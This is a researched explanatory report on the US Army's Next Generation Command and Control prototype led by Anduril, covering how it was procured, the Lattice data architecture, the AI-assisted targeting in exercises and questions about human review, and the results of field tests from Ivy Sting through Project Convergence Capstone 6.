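# Anduril and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype

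## What did the Army ask Anduril to build, and why?

On July 18, 2025, the US Army announced a $99.6 million agreement with Anduril, which led a team of technology firms, for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The team had 11 months to deliver it to the 4th Infantry Division, headquartered at Fort Carson, Colorado. NGC2 is the Army's effort to replace the many separate computer systems its commanders use to follow and direct a battle. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025), the team had to supply hardware, software and applications that share a common data layer, at a scale covering several brigades, their headquarters and the division's supporting units.

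Anduril is an American defense technology company, founded in 2017, that sells the government software platforms and the hardware that runs with them. Bloomberg Government's *US Army Awards Anduril Contract Worth as Much as $20 billion* (2026), a report on a later and much larger Army contract, still called it a "startup."

### The old systems

Command and control means learning what is happening on a battlefield, deciding what to do, and getting units to do it. A division can have well over 10,000 soldiers, so its commander relies on staff sections for intelligence, logistics, airspace and fires (artillery, rocket and similar strikes). Each function had its own computer system. In Defense News' *US Army punches the gas on next gen command and control* (2025), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, put the total at 17 separate acquisition programs. The Army had accumulated them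 over some 20 years of counterterrorism wars.

Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis (2025) acknowledged in *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control* that each system did its own job well, but moving information between systems was difficult. At a Pentagon briefing, he described an intelligence officer who copies data from his system onto a sticky note, walks across the command post and hands it to a fires officer, who types it into a different system. Soldiers said in DefenseScoop's *How the Army built Next-Gen Command and Control* that drone video also sometimes went only to the intelligence staff, who then had to relay what they saw to the people directing the tanks.

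This is slow, and it is also dangerous, because people who have to hand each other notes have to sit together. Maj. Gen. Brett Sylvia, who commanded the 101st Airborne Division, said in DefenseScoop's *Parallel tracks aim to improve current Army C2 while pursuing long-term options* (2024) that the intelligence, fires and operations systems each worked in isolation, and that the Army got around this with large command posts full of people, tents, vehicles and racks of servers. A post of that size takes a long time to move and emits a lot of radio energy, so an enemy with drones and long-range weapons can find it and hit it.

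*The Graveyard of Command Posts* (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023), by three US Army officers, draws its lessons from Chornobaivka, an airfield outside Kherson where Russian forces suffered heavy losses throughout 2022. The Army's lessons-learned center also studied a Ukrainian manual on hiding battalion command posts, and *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* (Ullrich and Moriarty, 2024) passed its advice on to American units. Lt. Gen. Xavier Brunson, then commander of the Army's I Corps, concluded that the Army's own command system would not survive against an advanced adversary. Command posts had to become small, scattered and quick to move, which only works if staff sections can share information from separate locations.

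### C2 Fix, the interim upgrade

The Army first responded with C2 Fix, a package of equipment it already owned or could buy off the shelf. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, reports that the package included 19 hardware technologies as of April 2025, including antennas on tethered drones, handheld devices that show a soldier's surroundings on a map, and kits that let different radios talk to each other. Three divisions and one brigade of a fourth received it.

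C2 Fix made command posts smaller and the network sturdier, but it did not bring the separate functions' data together. In *The C2 Fix Initiative*, Maj. Gen. Michelle Donahue (2025) reported that supply units with the new software still had to enter their logistics status by hand at every level of command because the software did not total the figures. Lt. Gen. John Morrison, the Army staff's senior officer for networks, compared C2 Fix to a highway that the next generation would drive on. NGC2 keeps some of the same satellite terminals and radios, but its designers started with the data.

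### Four layers

The Army describes NGC2 as a "technology stack", a term from commercial software for a set of layers that each do one kind of work for the layer above. GAO's definitions come to this:

- **Transport** moves data between users, over radios and satellite links.
- **Infrastructure** is the computing and storage, partly in the cloud and partly on machines that can work without it.
- **Data** is the common source that every application reads from, with analytic and machine-learning services to sort what comes in.
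- **Applications** are the tools that soldiers actually see, such as the shared map.

(Ellis, writing a month before the award, gave a slightly different list, with an "integration" layer where the Army now has infrastructure. He assigned it the machine-learning work that GAO places in the data layer.)

Ellis gives the example of an intelligence soldier who marks an enemy position on the map with a red X. In the old arrangement, the X stayed in the intelligence system. In NGC2, it goes into the data layer, and nobody has to retype information to move it between applications. The fires application reads the X's location when it plans a strike. As the guns fire, the logistics application can track the remaining rounds and predict when the battery will need more.

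The Army also wants command and control to be "software-defined", meaning that it can change what a system does by changing the program, without replacing the hardware. C2 Fix had already provided a modest example. Many Army vehicles carried Joint Battle Command-Platform, a system that shows crews where friendly units are. Donahue described a "software-only upgrade" that replaced its program with a newer one, Mounted Mission Command, so that vehicles and soldiers on foot could share one picture. But the logistics version of the system had not received the upgrade, so supply units could exchange less data with the troops they supported.

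Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff at the time, wanted a bigger change. For example, he wanted the Army's main artillery control system to be an application on a tablet instead of one or two trucks and 10 people, according to DefenseScoop's *Army developing next generation of command and control for all units, echelons* (2024).

### From a desert demonstration to a division

Anduril joined the Army's experiments in late 2023, according to its announcement, reprinted in full in Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril Awarded $99.6M for U.S. Army Next Generation Command and Control Prototype*. In March 2024 Anduril, Palantir and Google showed an early version at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence, the Army's main experiment with new technology. It ran on unclassified data, and soldiers from a cavalry squadron used it to call for fire and to see friendly and enemy positions.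 Ellis later admitted that much of the network behind it was pretend. That September the Army put the software on real radios, jammed them and knocked users off the network to test how the software performed.

The larger trial came in March 2025, at Project Convergence Capstone 5. The Army fitted NGC2 to the tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles of one armored battalion, the 2nd Battalion, 37th Armor Regiment, and linked it with brigade, division and corps headquarters. Earlier network upgrades had gone first to light infantry units, which have fewer vehicles to equip. This time the Army started with an armored unit, the hardest case, and its engineers had to 3D-print racks to mount the antennas and radios. The system also carried classified information at scale for the first time.

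Ellis wrote that the battalion made decisions faster and defeated the Army unit that played the enemy. Its commander, Lt. Col. Tad Coleman, gave a similar account at an industry meeting described in *Army looks to industry for rapid continuous C2 transformation* (Walker, 2025). He said data reached him faster and across longer distances than in earlier exercises at the same training center with the old equipment. Both accounts are favorable, but Ellis ran the program and was about to command the division that would test it next, and he gave no timings. In the Army's own report from the exercise, *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence* (Heininger, 2025), officials stressed that the equipment was not a final product.

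One battalion is also a small part of a division. Scaling up to a division adds aviation, artillery and supply units, many more vehicles and much more data. The July agreement paid for that expansion. The Army planned to remove the equipment from the battalion's vehicles and send it to the 4th Infantry Division as a starting point.

### Two ways around ordinary procurement

The Army used an other transaction agreement (OTA), a type of prototype agreement that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most government purchases. An OTA lets contracting officers write terms for each project instead of using the standard ones, as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains. A project must meet at least one of the conditions set by law. One is that a "nontraditional" defense contractor takes part, roughly meaning a firm that has done no defense work under the full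 federal cost-accounting standards for at least a year. Anduril certified itself as one, and the Army accepted that.

A commercial solutions opening (CSO) is a standing call for commercial proposals. The Army can use one to choose a supplier, then sign an agreement such as an OTA with that supplier. It publishes a broad description of the problem and picks from the proposals at intervals, so it doesn't have to write a detailed specification or start a new solicitation for each purchase. The Army issued its call for NGC2 in May 2025 and will keep it open until May 2027 (U.S. Army, 2025). DefenseScoop's *Next summer could be culmination of bridge network and next-gen C2* reports that the first round drew more than 80 white papers.

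Anduril appears not to have won its $99.6 million award through the CSO. In July, the Army called the award a "continuation" of an existing OTA and described the CSO as a separate competition for other vendors. The U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)* (2025) credits Lockheed Martin's agreement to the CSO and states that the Army had "recently extended" Anduril's. Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, then acting head of the office that buys Army networks, had laid out this "hybrid" plan in May, with one track to keep the momentum from the March trial and another for a competition. GAO lists Anduril's award under the CSO, next to a smaller one to Lockheed for a rival prototype, but the Army's own announcements are better evidence here.

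So the July award extended an earlier agreement, and Anduril did not have to win the 2025 competition to get it. GAO's listing may reflect later paperwork, since GAO also notes that the Army can include earlier agreements in awards under the CSO and that the Army considers Anduril's prototype a continuation of previous work. Neither Army announcement gives the date or value of the original agreement.

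Anduril calls the 18 months of experiments before the award competitive, but whether they were competitive enough was already in question that spring. In DefenseScoop's *What will the Army’s Next-Gen C2 contract look like?*, a former acquisition official argued that the Army needed a very clear answer on whether competition among prototypes could justify moving to production without another competition.

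Chaney said that NGC2 would also skip the traditional developmental and operational tests. Evaluators would instead collect their data at the exercises, and the Army would accept some failures along the way. Neither contracting method accounts for this decision.

### The team and its test

As late as December 2024 the Army's plan was to have no single lead company, only a "team of teams", according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards ‘Team Anduril’ nearly $100M to lead NGC2 prototype*. The July award put Anduril in front, with six named partners. Anduril's announcement did not set out who would do what, so for most of them the best guide is the firm's usual business:

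| Company | Part or main business |
|---|---|
| Anduril | Team lead; its Lattice software connects sensors, vehicles and applications |
| Palantir | Its Foundry data platform works with Lattice in the data layer |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing |
| Striveworks | Software for building and monitoring machine-learning models |
| Govini | Analysis of defense supply and logistics data |
| Instant Connect Enterprise | Voice software that links radios, phones and computers |
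| Research Innovations | Custom software for the military |

The one test the Army announced was that the 4th Infantry Division would use the prototype as its primary command-and-control system at Project Convergence Capstone 6 in the summer of 2026. This is more demanding than another demonstration, because a division that depends on the system in a mock battle will quickly notice if it stops working. But the July announcement set no target for how much faster strikes should happen and no limit on how long the network could be down. Chaney said the Army would at some point have to make a "leap of faith" from C2 Fix to NGC2, and he expected that to happen with the 4th Infantry Division at Capstone 6.

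## How do Lattice and the other software turn battlefield data into decisions?

Lattice Mesh is the part of Anduril's Lattice platform that shares data between machines, and in NGC2 it works alongside Palantir's Foundry. The two mostly take a reading from one machine, convert it to a form other machines can use, and copy it to the people who need it. They use AI models at only a few points.

### From a radar to a tablet

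The Q-53 is an Army radar that tracks incoming shells and rockets to locate the enemy weapons that fired them. Its data used to pass through several older systems before reaching the units that needed it. At Ivy Sting 2, the division's second NGC2 exercise, in November 2025, Anduril put one of its Voyager field computers next to the radar. According to Anduril's article *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2*, reprinted by ASDNews, the Voyager translated the raw radar data into NGC2's format and shared it across the network immediately.

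Sensors produce data in different formats, and in the past a central hub usually converted it. The data had to reach the hub over long links that an enemy could jam. Lattice Mesh converts the data at the unit instead. By December 2024 it had translators for more than 100 types of sensor, according to Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* (2024), and Anduril had just released a software kit that let other companies write translators for their own products.

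Translation produces what Anduril calls an "entity", a data record for anything that matters on the shared map. Anduril's *Entities overview* compares it to a "bag of components", where a component is a field such as a location. Every entity needs an identifier, a marker that it is live, an expiry time and the name of the program that created it. The other components depend on which of three kinds it is:

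- An **asset** is something that an operator or another system controls, such as a friendly drone.
- A **track** is something that a sensor has detected and friendly forces do not control, such as an unknown vehicle.
- A **geo-entity** is a point or shape on the map, such as an airfield.

(The Q-53 is on Anduril's list of equipment with its own map icon, and so are "point of origin" and "point of impact".)

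An entity can be incomplete. A radar may show where a shell came from but not what fired it, and Anduril tells programmers to expect such gaps because a partial record is still useful. Entities also expire. In one of Anduril's examples, an aircraft track disappears five minutes after it was created unless it is refreshed. The programmer of each connection chooses the expiry time. If it is too long, the map fills with vehicles that have left, and if it is too short, a tank may disappear from the map while it is still there.

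Lattice's other basic record is the "task", an instruction to do something. Anduril's *Tasks overview* gives the example of sending a robot to investigate an area. A machine, software, a group or a human can accept a task. Lattice marks the task as sent, whoever accepted it reports progress, and it ends as done or failed.

The computer beside the radar is a "node", the term for any computer that runs Lattice. Nodes can be in vehicles, in command posts or on soldiers, and not all of them have to be Anduril hardware. Maj. Gen. Ellis, the division's commander, told The Washington Times (2025) that programmers had adapted a computer already installed in his Stryker armored vehicle. The radar's node publishes the enemy firing position, and applications on other nodes subscribe to the kinds of data they need. A fires officer's application can then show the position on a tablet. Copies also go to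 applications in the cloud. The division first used the cloud together with its field computers at Ivy Sting 2.

### When the links are slow or cut

Anduril's *Principles*, a short guide for programmers, calls the design "local-first", meaning that applications must be designed for a network that may drop out at any time. Each application therefore publishes only to its local node, and the mesh passes the data on when it can. Each node keeps its own version of the shared map. In an older version of its *Entities overview*, Anduril wrote that these maps "eventually" become consistent.

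A battalion that loses its satellite link can keep using and updating its own map, but tracks that only headquarters could refresh will expire. Headquarters will not see what the battalion adds, so for a while the two will work from different pictures. The overview gives no rule for what happens if each labels the same track differently before the link returns. According to Verdict's *Anduril Industries files patent for secure communication system with lattice mesh*, Anduril has applied for a patent that includes a "backfill database" of stored messages. This might help a node catch up, but a patent application is not evidence of how the fielded system works.

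When a link is slow, administrators can filter which entities go to which nodes. The nodes exchange data in a compact binary format that uses 30 to 50 percent less bandwidth than JSON, a common text format, according to Anduril's *Building with Lattice*. Anduril also says in ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024) that the mesh chooses among the available paths so that critical data moves first.

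Photographs and other files travel separately. According to Anduril's *Objects overview*, a node first checks its own storage for a file, then requests it from neighbors at the same level, and then from the level above. The node keeps a copy of what it finds, so a drone photograph does not have to cross the long-distance link again when a second soldier opens it.

Anduril wrote in a release carried by ASDNews that the Army cut a unit's satellite, commercial and headquarters links during Ivy Sting 5, in March 2026, and that soldiers could still share data locally and carry an electronic-warfare target through to a strike. GAO reports that after the previous exercise, the Army's testers put off assessing how the data layer and the cloud exchange data over poor or broken links until later events. Success with local sharing does not show that this exchange works.

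### Who supplies what

Palantir describes Foundry as the "cloud data layer" and Lattice as the "tactical data layer". In 2024, Margaret Palmieri, a senior official in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, told Breaking Defense why one product might not be enough. Her office, which bought Lattice Mesh for wider military use, had first hoped to find a single tool for everything. Its experiments showed that headquarters need huge amounts of data for plans that take hours or days, while frontline commanders need much less data, but immediately. She said Lattice Mesh was "really good" at exchanging data quickly but "not the answer for everything".

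In the division's prototype, applications draw their data from a cloud architecture that Palantir designed. Much of that data passes through computers that Anduril built or installed. Anduril also writes much of the code that extracts information from older equipment, such as the reading on a vehicle's digital fuel gauge. Palantir's Target Workbench application tracks each target and allocates resources to it.

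Raft, a technology firm, joined the work on the data layer in June 2026. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) lists Raft's responsibilities as registries, data transformation and data federation. In software, a registry is usually a catalog of data and services, transformation is translation between formats, and federation lets a user search several separate stores as if they were one. The Army's testers had already named smoother data translation as a priority for later exercises. Anduril's nodes also translate data, and the announcement does not explain how the two companies divide the work.

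Microsoft's part is hard to establish. Defense-Aerospace's *US Army Awards Anduril $100M Contract to Build Next-Gen C2 System* lists it as the provider of "cloud and edge services" but cites no source. (The same list gives Striveworks's role as "software integration", although Anduril credits Striveworks with the AI models.) Five months before the award, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure service would be Anduril's preferred cloud for an Army headset program and for Anduril's AI technologies. This makes a cloud role likely but does not show which parts of NGC2 run on Azure.

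### The Ivy Sting 2 strike

At Ivy Sting 2 the division used this network for an artillery strike in which AI models found the target. Anduril gives the sequence as follows:

1. A Ghost-X, a reconnaissance drone made by Anduril, sent live video over Lattice Mesh.
2. AI models searched the video and identified a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. They ran on Chariot, Striveworks' platform for training and using such models.
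3. Sky Saber, another Striveworks application, took that result and designated the tank as hostile.
4. Lattice Mesh carried the information to the soldiers who coordinated fires. They reviewed it and decided to strike.
5. The artillery fired.
6. The same models compared images from before and after the strike to check for a hit.

Ellis gave a more modest description at a press briefing that week. In the transcript, U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), he said the team had spent the previous week training the models on "hulks", old vehicles that the division shoots at on its own range. There was one target, and the soldiers more or less knew where it was. The strike therefore showed that the system's parts connect, but it didn't test whether the models can find a camouflaged tank on unfamiliar ground or tell it from a truck. Joseph Welch, the Army's executive lead for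 NGC2, acknowledged that much depends on terrain and environment, and said the Army wanted to be able to adjust models in the field.

The third step needs more explanation than the release gives. On a range where the only tank is a target, a program can label any tank "hostile" and be right. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so in a real war the type of tank is not enough to tell whose it is. Anduril does not mention Sky Saber using any evidence other than the identification of the tank. In an example from Lattice's older documentation, an operator following the unit's procedures marks a track as hostile by hand, and the mesh then copies the change to other nodes, as it would even if the label were wrong.

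Ellis also said that the drone's video went to the cloud and the people using the models downloaded it from there. Lattice Mesh can pass a target between neighboring vehicles without an outside link, but by his account this detection needed one.

### AFATDS and AXS

After soldiers approve a target, somebody has to choose a gun and calculate how to aim it. Artillery crews used to do the calculation with charts and protractors. The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which entered service in 1995, made the calculation digital and also helps staff plan and coordinate fires.

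Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* describes the many steps in the process around AFATDS. An intelligence system sends a target to the division's strike cell, where staff vet it by hand. The target then goes to the Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, which manages the airspace and selects the weapon. If that cell chooses artillery, a fire control element picks the unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and a fire direction cell handles the firing. Col. Charlie Brown, who commanded the division's artillery, said AFATDS had worked well in mostly static counterinsurgency campaigns, but he did not think it could keep up with a fast-moving war.

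The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) is the new fire-control software. Like AFATDS, it calculates fire missions and sends them to the guns, but it is one of several applications that run on the shared data. In the first exercise, forward observers entered information through a map application on Android devices, Target Workbench managed the targets, and AXS ran the missions at the guns, according to Anduril's account, which Soldier Systems Daily reposted as *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*. Anduril planned to feed AXS data to Ark, a logistics application from Govini.

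The first version of AXS, in July 2025, handled rocket missions, and programmers added other weapons and munitions over the following months. Ellis said soldiers could ask for a change and sometimes have it the next day. Other steps are still necessary, such as making sure that no friendly aircraft is in the path of the shells, and at Ivy Sting 2 the new tools for clearing airspace did not yet connect to AXS.

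### Where the AI is, and where a person decides

An ammunition count, a vehicle's position and a radar reading can all reach a commander's map without any AI. The software only has to carry and translate them. In targeting, the companies describe four AI functions. The strike combined three of them, namely detection, target designation and damage assessment, and the fourth is the suggestion of courses of action. (Ark, which according to Defence Industries' *Govini Selected as a Core Partner for U.S. Army's Next Phase* (2025) predicts supply needs with AI, is a separate use.)

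Anduril gives an example of the fourth from Ivy Sting 5. A special operations unit identified a target and passed it to the Army, where Lattice generated several possible responses. A commander reviewed them and chose one, and the target then went to a Marine Corps rocket launcher unit. Striveworks' Chariot Forge takes on more of the staff's work. SoldierMod describes it as software that continuously checks targets against the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement, and recommends weapons.

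Anduril says a person approved the strike in one exercise and chose the response in another. The company also wrote that humans stayed in control "at every stage" of the Ivy Sting 2 strike, but it did not describe a separate review of the hostile label or the damage assessment. At the November 2025 briefing, Greg Jaffe of *The New York Times* asked whether humans still always had eyes on the target before the decision to fire. "Yep," Ellis replied. "Today we're still early on." He expected machines to sort and prioritize video as the number of feeds grew, and he did not promise that humans would always see the target before a strike in the future.

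Lattice's published task format also does not guarantee that a task has been approved. Its required fields record who created the task, which can be an operator or a program, but not who approved it. The application or the unit's own procedures would have to add an approval step.

Jaffe's question reflects a worry that review can become a formality. People under pressure to act quickly tend to accept a stream of plausible recommendations, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A soldier might still press the button, but with only a few seconds to look and no independent reason to doubt the label.

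The Army and the companies answer that the software makes review easier. Anduril wrote that the AI reduced the mental load on operators, and Ellis said that people who watch many video feeds get tired. Welch said that soldiers could quickly reject false targets because the software had already picked out where to look, so they were "not searching everywhere". He also put air defense and other rapid-fire control systems outside the core of NGC2, connected to it through interfaces, because safety has to come first in those systems.

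This answer is reasonable for a false alarm that a soldier can recognize on the screen. It is weaker for a convincing mistake, and it does not cover a tank that the model misses, since soldiers who no longer search everywhere are less likely to find it themselves. Welch added that soldiers' responses to recommendations help train the models. If soldiers approve too readily, the models could also learn from the wrong recommendations they approved.

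Published figures would help settle this, but neither the Army nor Striveworks has disclosed how often the models flag non-targets or miss real targets. There are also no public figures for how many recommendations soldiers rejected or how long they spent on each.

### Data that never reaches the software

Ellis told The Washington Times that "everything goes into the data layer". He was sitting in a Stryker and pointed to a scrap of cardboard on its wall. In a first sergeant's vehicle, he said, the status of everything in the unit is written on ration-pack cardboard behind the radio. Soldiers also write map coordinates on vehicle windows with wet-erase markers. They do this because it always works, and nobody has time to repair a tablet in a fight.

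Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command business, said the first priority was stable infrastructure that could turn what soldiers do into digital data, and that better tools would come later. Gun chiefs, for example, used to record their remaining ammunition on a paper form, which a mesh network cannot share. With NGC2 they enter the count on a tablet, and it goes into the shared data. A soldier still has to type the number, though, so the logistics staff will see an old figure if he is too busy to update it.

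Old machines cause a similar problem. Wind and air density change a shell's path, so cannon crews need detailed weather data. In December 2025 that data still came from a system more than 15 years old, and the division struggled to bring it securely into NGC2.

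## What did a year of field tests show?

The 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype in seven exercises between September 2025 and July 2026, starting with howitzers on its own range in Colorado and finishing with a mock war in the Mojave Desert. The system grew quickly, and the division was able to use it to fight. It is harder to say whether it beats the old systems, and by how much, because most of the published speeds come from the Army or Anduril and have no comparable figure for the older equipment.

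There were five Ivy Sting exercises, then Ivy Mass, then Project Convergence Capstone 6 (PC-C6), though press reports number them differently. *4ID conducts final iteration of Ivy Sting* (U.S. Army, 2026), from Fort Carson's press office, called the March 2026 exercise the "fifth and final" Ivy Sting. *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (Defense One, 2026) called Ivy Sting 4 the fifth in the series, which looks like a mistake. DefenseScoop (2026) counted six "sprints" because it included Ivy Mass.

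| Exercise | Dates | What the division tried |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting 1 | September 14–18, 2025 | Howitzer missions with new fire-control software |
| Ivy Sting 2 | November 2025 | Field computers and the cloud together |
| Ivy Sting 3 | December 2025 | A mobile line of towed guns that takes firing orders from division headquarters |
| Ivy Sting 4 | January 26–February 6, 2026 | Six networked artillery systems, Marine Corps data, a lost cloud link |
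| Ivy Sting 5 | March 9–13, 2026 | Connections from the division down to companies |
| Ivy Mass | May 2026 | Two brigades against a live opposing force |
| PC-C6 | July 20–29, 2026 | Division-scale combat in the desert |

### The first firings

Ivy Sting 1 was almost entirely about artillery. According to the Army's own account, *‘It’s about lethal formations’* (Heininger, 2025), AXS arrived on a Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it on Monday and fired with it that afternoon. Breaking Defense (2025) called this first use "admittedly narrow".

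In an account that Soldier Systems Daily reprinted, Anduril reported 26 live missions and said crews were "digitally ready in under 30 seconds". That is the time a crew needs to get its digital connection working, not the time from spotting a target to firing a shell. Anduril wrote that crews with the old system, AFATDS, often had to troubleshoot their connections first, but it did not say how long that took.

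The second exercise added the cloud and the drone-guided strike on a T-72. AXS had a harder job in Ivy Sting 3, where the division wanted a line of towed cannons to operate on the move and its platoons to take firing orders from division headquarters. According to a Washington Times reporter who was there, the cannons fired and many orders went through, but AXS could not yet calculate all the required missions. One soldier called the result an "admin shoot", slang for firing that meets a requirement but isn't realistic training.

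The newspaper reported that the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives but did not list them, so it is hard to tell how much the AXS failure counted. Ellis called the plan "massively aspirational" and said the missing code was not due until January. Anduril had written in September that it pulled a January 2026 milestone forward to the first exercise. Both statements may be true, since the early firing used a beta version and the full software was evidently not ahead of schedule too.

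The division also reported faster strike clearance at Ivy Sting 3. Before a strike, staff must check that the airspace is clear, friendly troops are safe and a weapon is ready. These checks used to take up to 20 minutes. "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds," said Maj. Walt Ange, who ran the division's cell for this work.

Ange is well placed to know, but 20 minutes is the slow end of the old range, and he did not give the number of missions or an average time for either system. It is also unclear which tools produced the improvement. At Ivy Sting 2, the new airspace tools did not yet connect to AXS. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) lists a single, more automated airspace picture as a new feature of Ivy Sting 4, two months after Ange spoke.

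### Six artillery systems and a lost cloud link

At Ivy Sting 4 the division went from one networked artillery system to six, Ellis told reporters. An Army howitzer also fired a live mission at a target the Marine Corps had supplied, using Marine data, and the Army sent its own fires data back into Marine systems. The two services' systems were not designed to exchange data, so this was an advance on the earlier exercises, which had mostly connected systems within the division.

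Anduril reported that data feeds rose from 14 at Ivy Sting 3 to more than 70 at Ivy Sting 4. But Anduril (2026) gave figures of "25+" for Ivy Sting 5 in March and 36 for Ivy Mass in May. The company must have either changed what it counted or dropped most of the feeds, so these figures cannot show steady growth.

The exercise also tested what happens when a unit loses its link. Without a satellite feed, a cavalry squadron had to find a simulated jammer and destroy it with mortars. Its commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, told Defense One that the squadron was "essentially cut off from the division's cloud" but could still follow the battle and do its work. When the link returned, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions.

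This is encouraging evidence about how Lattice syncs its separate local maps, but it is one officer's description of one squadron. He did not mention whether the squadron and the division had changed the same track in the meantime.

Sensors began to collect data that soldiers used to keep on paper. Sensors on a tank, a Bradley and several Strykers reported fuel and ammunition automatically, and soldiers wore sensors that tracked their vital signs so that medics and commanders could see who was hurt. The division planned to use the vehicle sensors across a battalion at the next exercise.

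### The Army's testers

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the office that buys NGC2, writes detailed reports on some of the exercises. GAO summarizes one of them, on an Ivy Sting held between January and February 2026. GAO does not number the exercise, but only Ivy Sting 4, which ran from January 26 through February 5 (U.S. Army, 2026), fits those dates.

The testers' findings were favorable for all four layers:

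- **Applications:** the AI and machine-learning tools had advanced.
- **Data:** the Army had combined data with other services and with allies.
- **Infrastructure:** the hardware could support what the software demanded.
- **Transport:** the radios and links were "resilient and effective", though "not stressed to the fullest capacity".

The network may have looked resilient only because nobody had pushed it hard enough, and the testers' own qualification leaves that possibility open. They also left for later events a review of the system's vulnerabilities and of how well it would survive new threats. GAO's summary contains no times, failure rates or error rates, so a reader cannot tell how effective the system was.

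Ivy Sting 5 followed a month later. Anduril says it took 10 days to equip a brigade's combat vehicles for the test and that it tripled the mesh to more than 65 field computers. The company also reported that targeting time fell "from hours to minutes" when a special operations unit's target went digitally to a Marine rocket launcher unit. Some of that gain is plausible because nobody had to retype the target between systems, but Anduril did not say how many targets it timed or what the "hours" figure was based on.

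### Ivy Mass

In May the division fought a mock battle, Ivy Mass, across Fort Carson and the Piñon Canyon training area, both in Colorado. An armored brigade and a Stryker brigade fought live opponents, with a second Stryker brigade in support. A "red team" of soldiers and specialists playing the enemy launched cyber and electronic attacks against them. Earlier Ivy Stings had included some of this, but Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian, who directed the red team's side, called Ivy Mass "a significant step forward" in scale and complexity.

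*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) lists the Army's goals, which were to shorten the average time from a sensor's detection to a decision, reduce soldiers' mental load, and keep critical systems available under attack. These are the right things to measure, but Bailey and Walker, who write for the Army office that buys the system, give no results for any of them and do not report what the red team managed to break.

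The figures that did appear describe size. They are Anduril's, from a text that MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026) reprinted:

| | Ivy Sting 5 | Ivy Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Field computers | about 65 | more than 130 |
| Soldiers' connected devices | about 10 | more than 2,500 |
| Applications | more than 20 | 40 |
| Sensors and effectors (weapons and other systems that act on a target) | more than 25 | 37 |

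Anduril wrote that the entire division was on the mesh, "not just selected brigades and battalions". According to the Army, only two brigades and their support units had the full set of layers. The Army's version is more likely, since Ellis later said that many of his brigades were away during the prototyping, on the southern US border and in the Middle East.

At earlier exercises, Anduril's staff had added new computers to the mesh and updated the software. At Ivy Mass, soldiers did this work, and the division's communications team brought every new field computer online. That matters more than another doubling of the mesh, because a unit at war can't count on having a contractor's engineers nearby. Soldiers also wrote eight add-ons. One soldier used AI coding tools to build Circle-X, a vehicle maintenance application that writes directly into the Army's logistics records.

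AXS had also changed. In March, Capt. Nicole Drago of the division's artillery told Jackson (2026), an Army writer, that Ivy Mass would be the artillery's first assessment of a version "fully integrated into the application and data layers", so the Ivy Stings had tested a less integrated one. Bailey and Walker quote a sergeant who describes officers following a fire mission from start to finish on their screens, but they do not say whether AXS could now calculate every type of mission it had failed to calculate in December.

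### Ten days in the Mojave

The Army had named PC-C6 as the test when it made the award. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Ellis's figure was about 8,900 people. He had an armored brigade, a Stryker brigade, a multinational brigade, an extra battalion, and parts of his aviation and supply brigades. They fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin full time and knows the ground.

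Even this did not load the network as a real war would. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a simulation team invented neighboring divisions and a corps headquarters, and generated the messages they would have sent. The team could increase this traffic as needed. Its models of jammed and broken links were less advanced, and its leader hoped to have a fuller model of such "non-kinetic" effects by the next experiment. The exercise therefore tested the network better under heavy traffic than under determined electronic attack, although soldiers did report that the opposing force jammed their drones.

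The division kept vendors out of the training area so that soldiers had to manage without them. Ellis told Axios that "what really worked was the common visualization", meaning that commanders could see their own soldiers and the suspected enemy on one map, so they could direct fires and move forces faster (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026).

Soldiers partly agreed. A reporter for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) spent four days at the exercise and spoke with dozens of soldiers, vendors and officials. Troops in the smaller units generally found the live location tracking and certain AI applications useful. The article also credits the prototype with a central part in making command posts smaller and harder to detect. This was the original reason for the effort, but no published account gives the number of people, tents or vehicles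 in a command post before and after.

The same soldiers had many complaints. Hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications were not fully useful because they did not show all the data soldiers needed. Ellis acknowledged the heat problem and said some soldiers had dealt with it by laying a T-shirt soaked in iced water over the antenna.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) adds that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and that others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards show that the division had not finished training its soldiers, but they are weak evidence against the software because ten days is a short time to learn to trust it.

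One complaint about an earlier version of the tablet software had already led to a fix. Troops had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to change this, and soldiers could then log in once.

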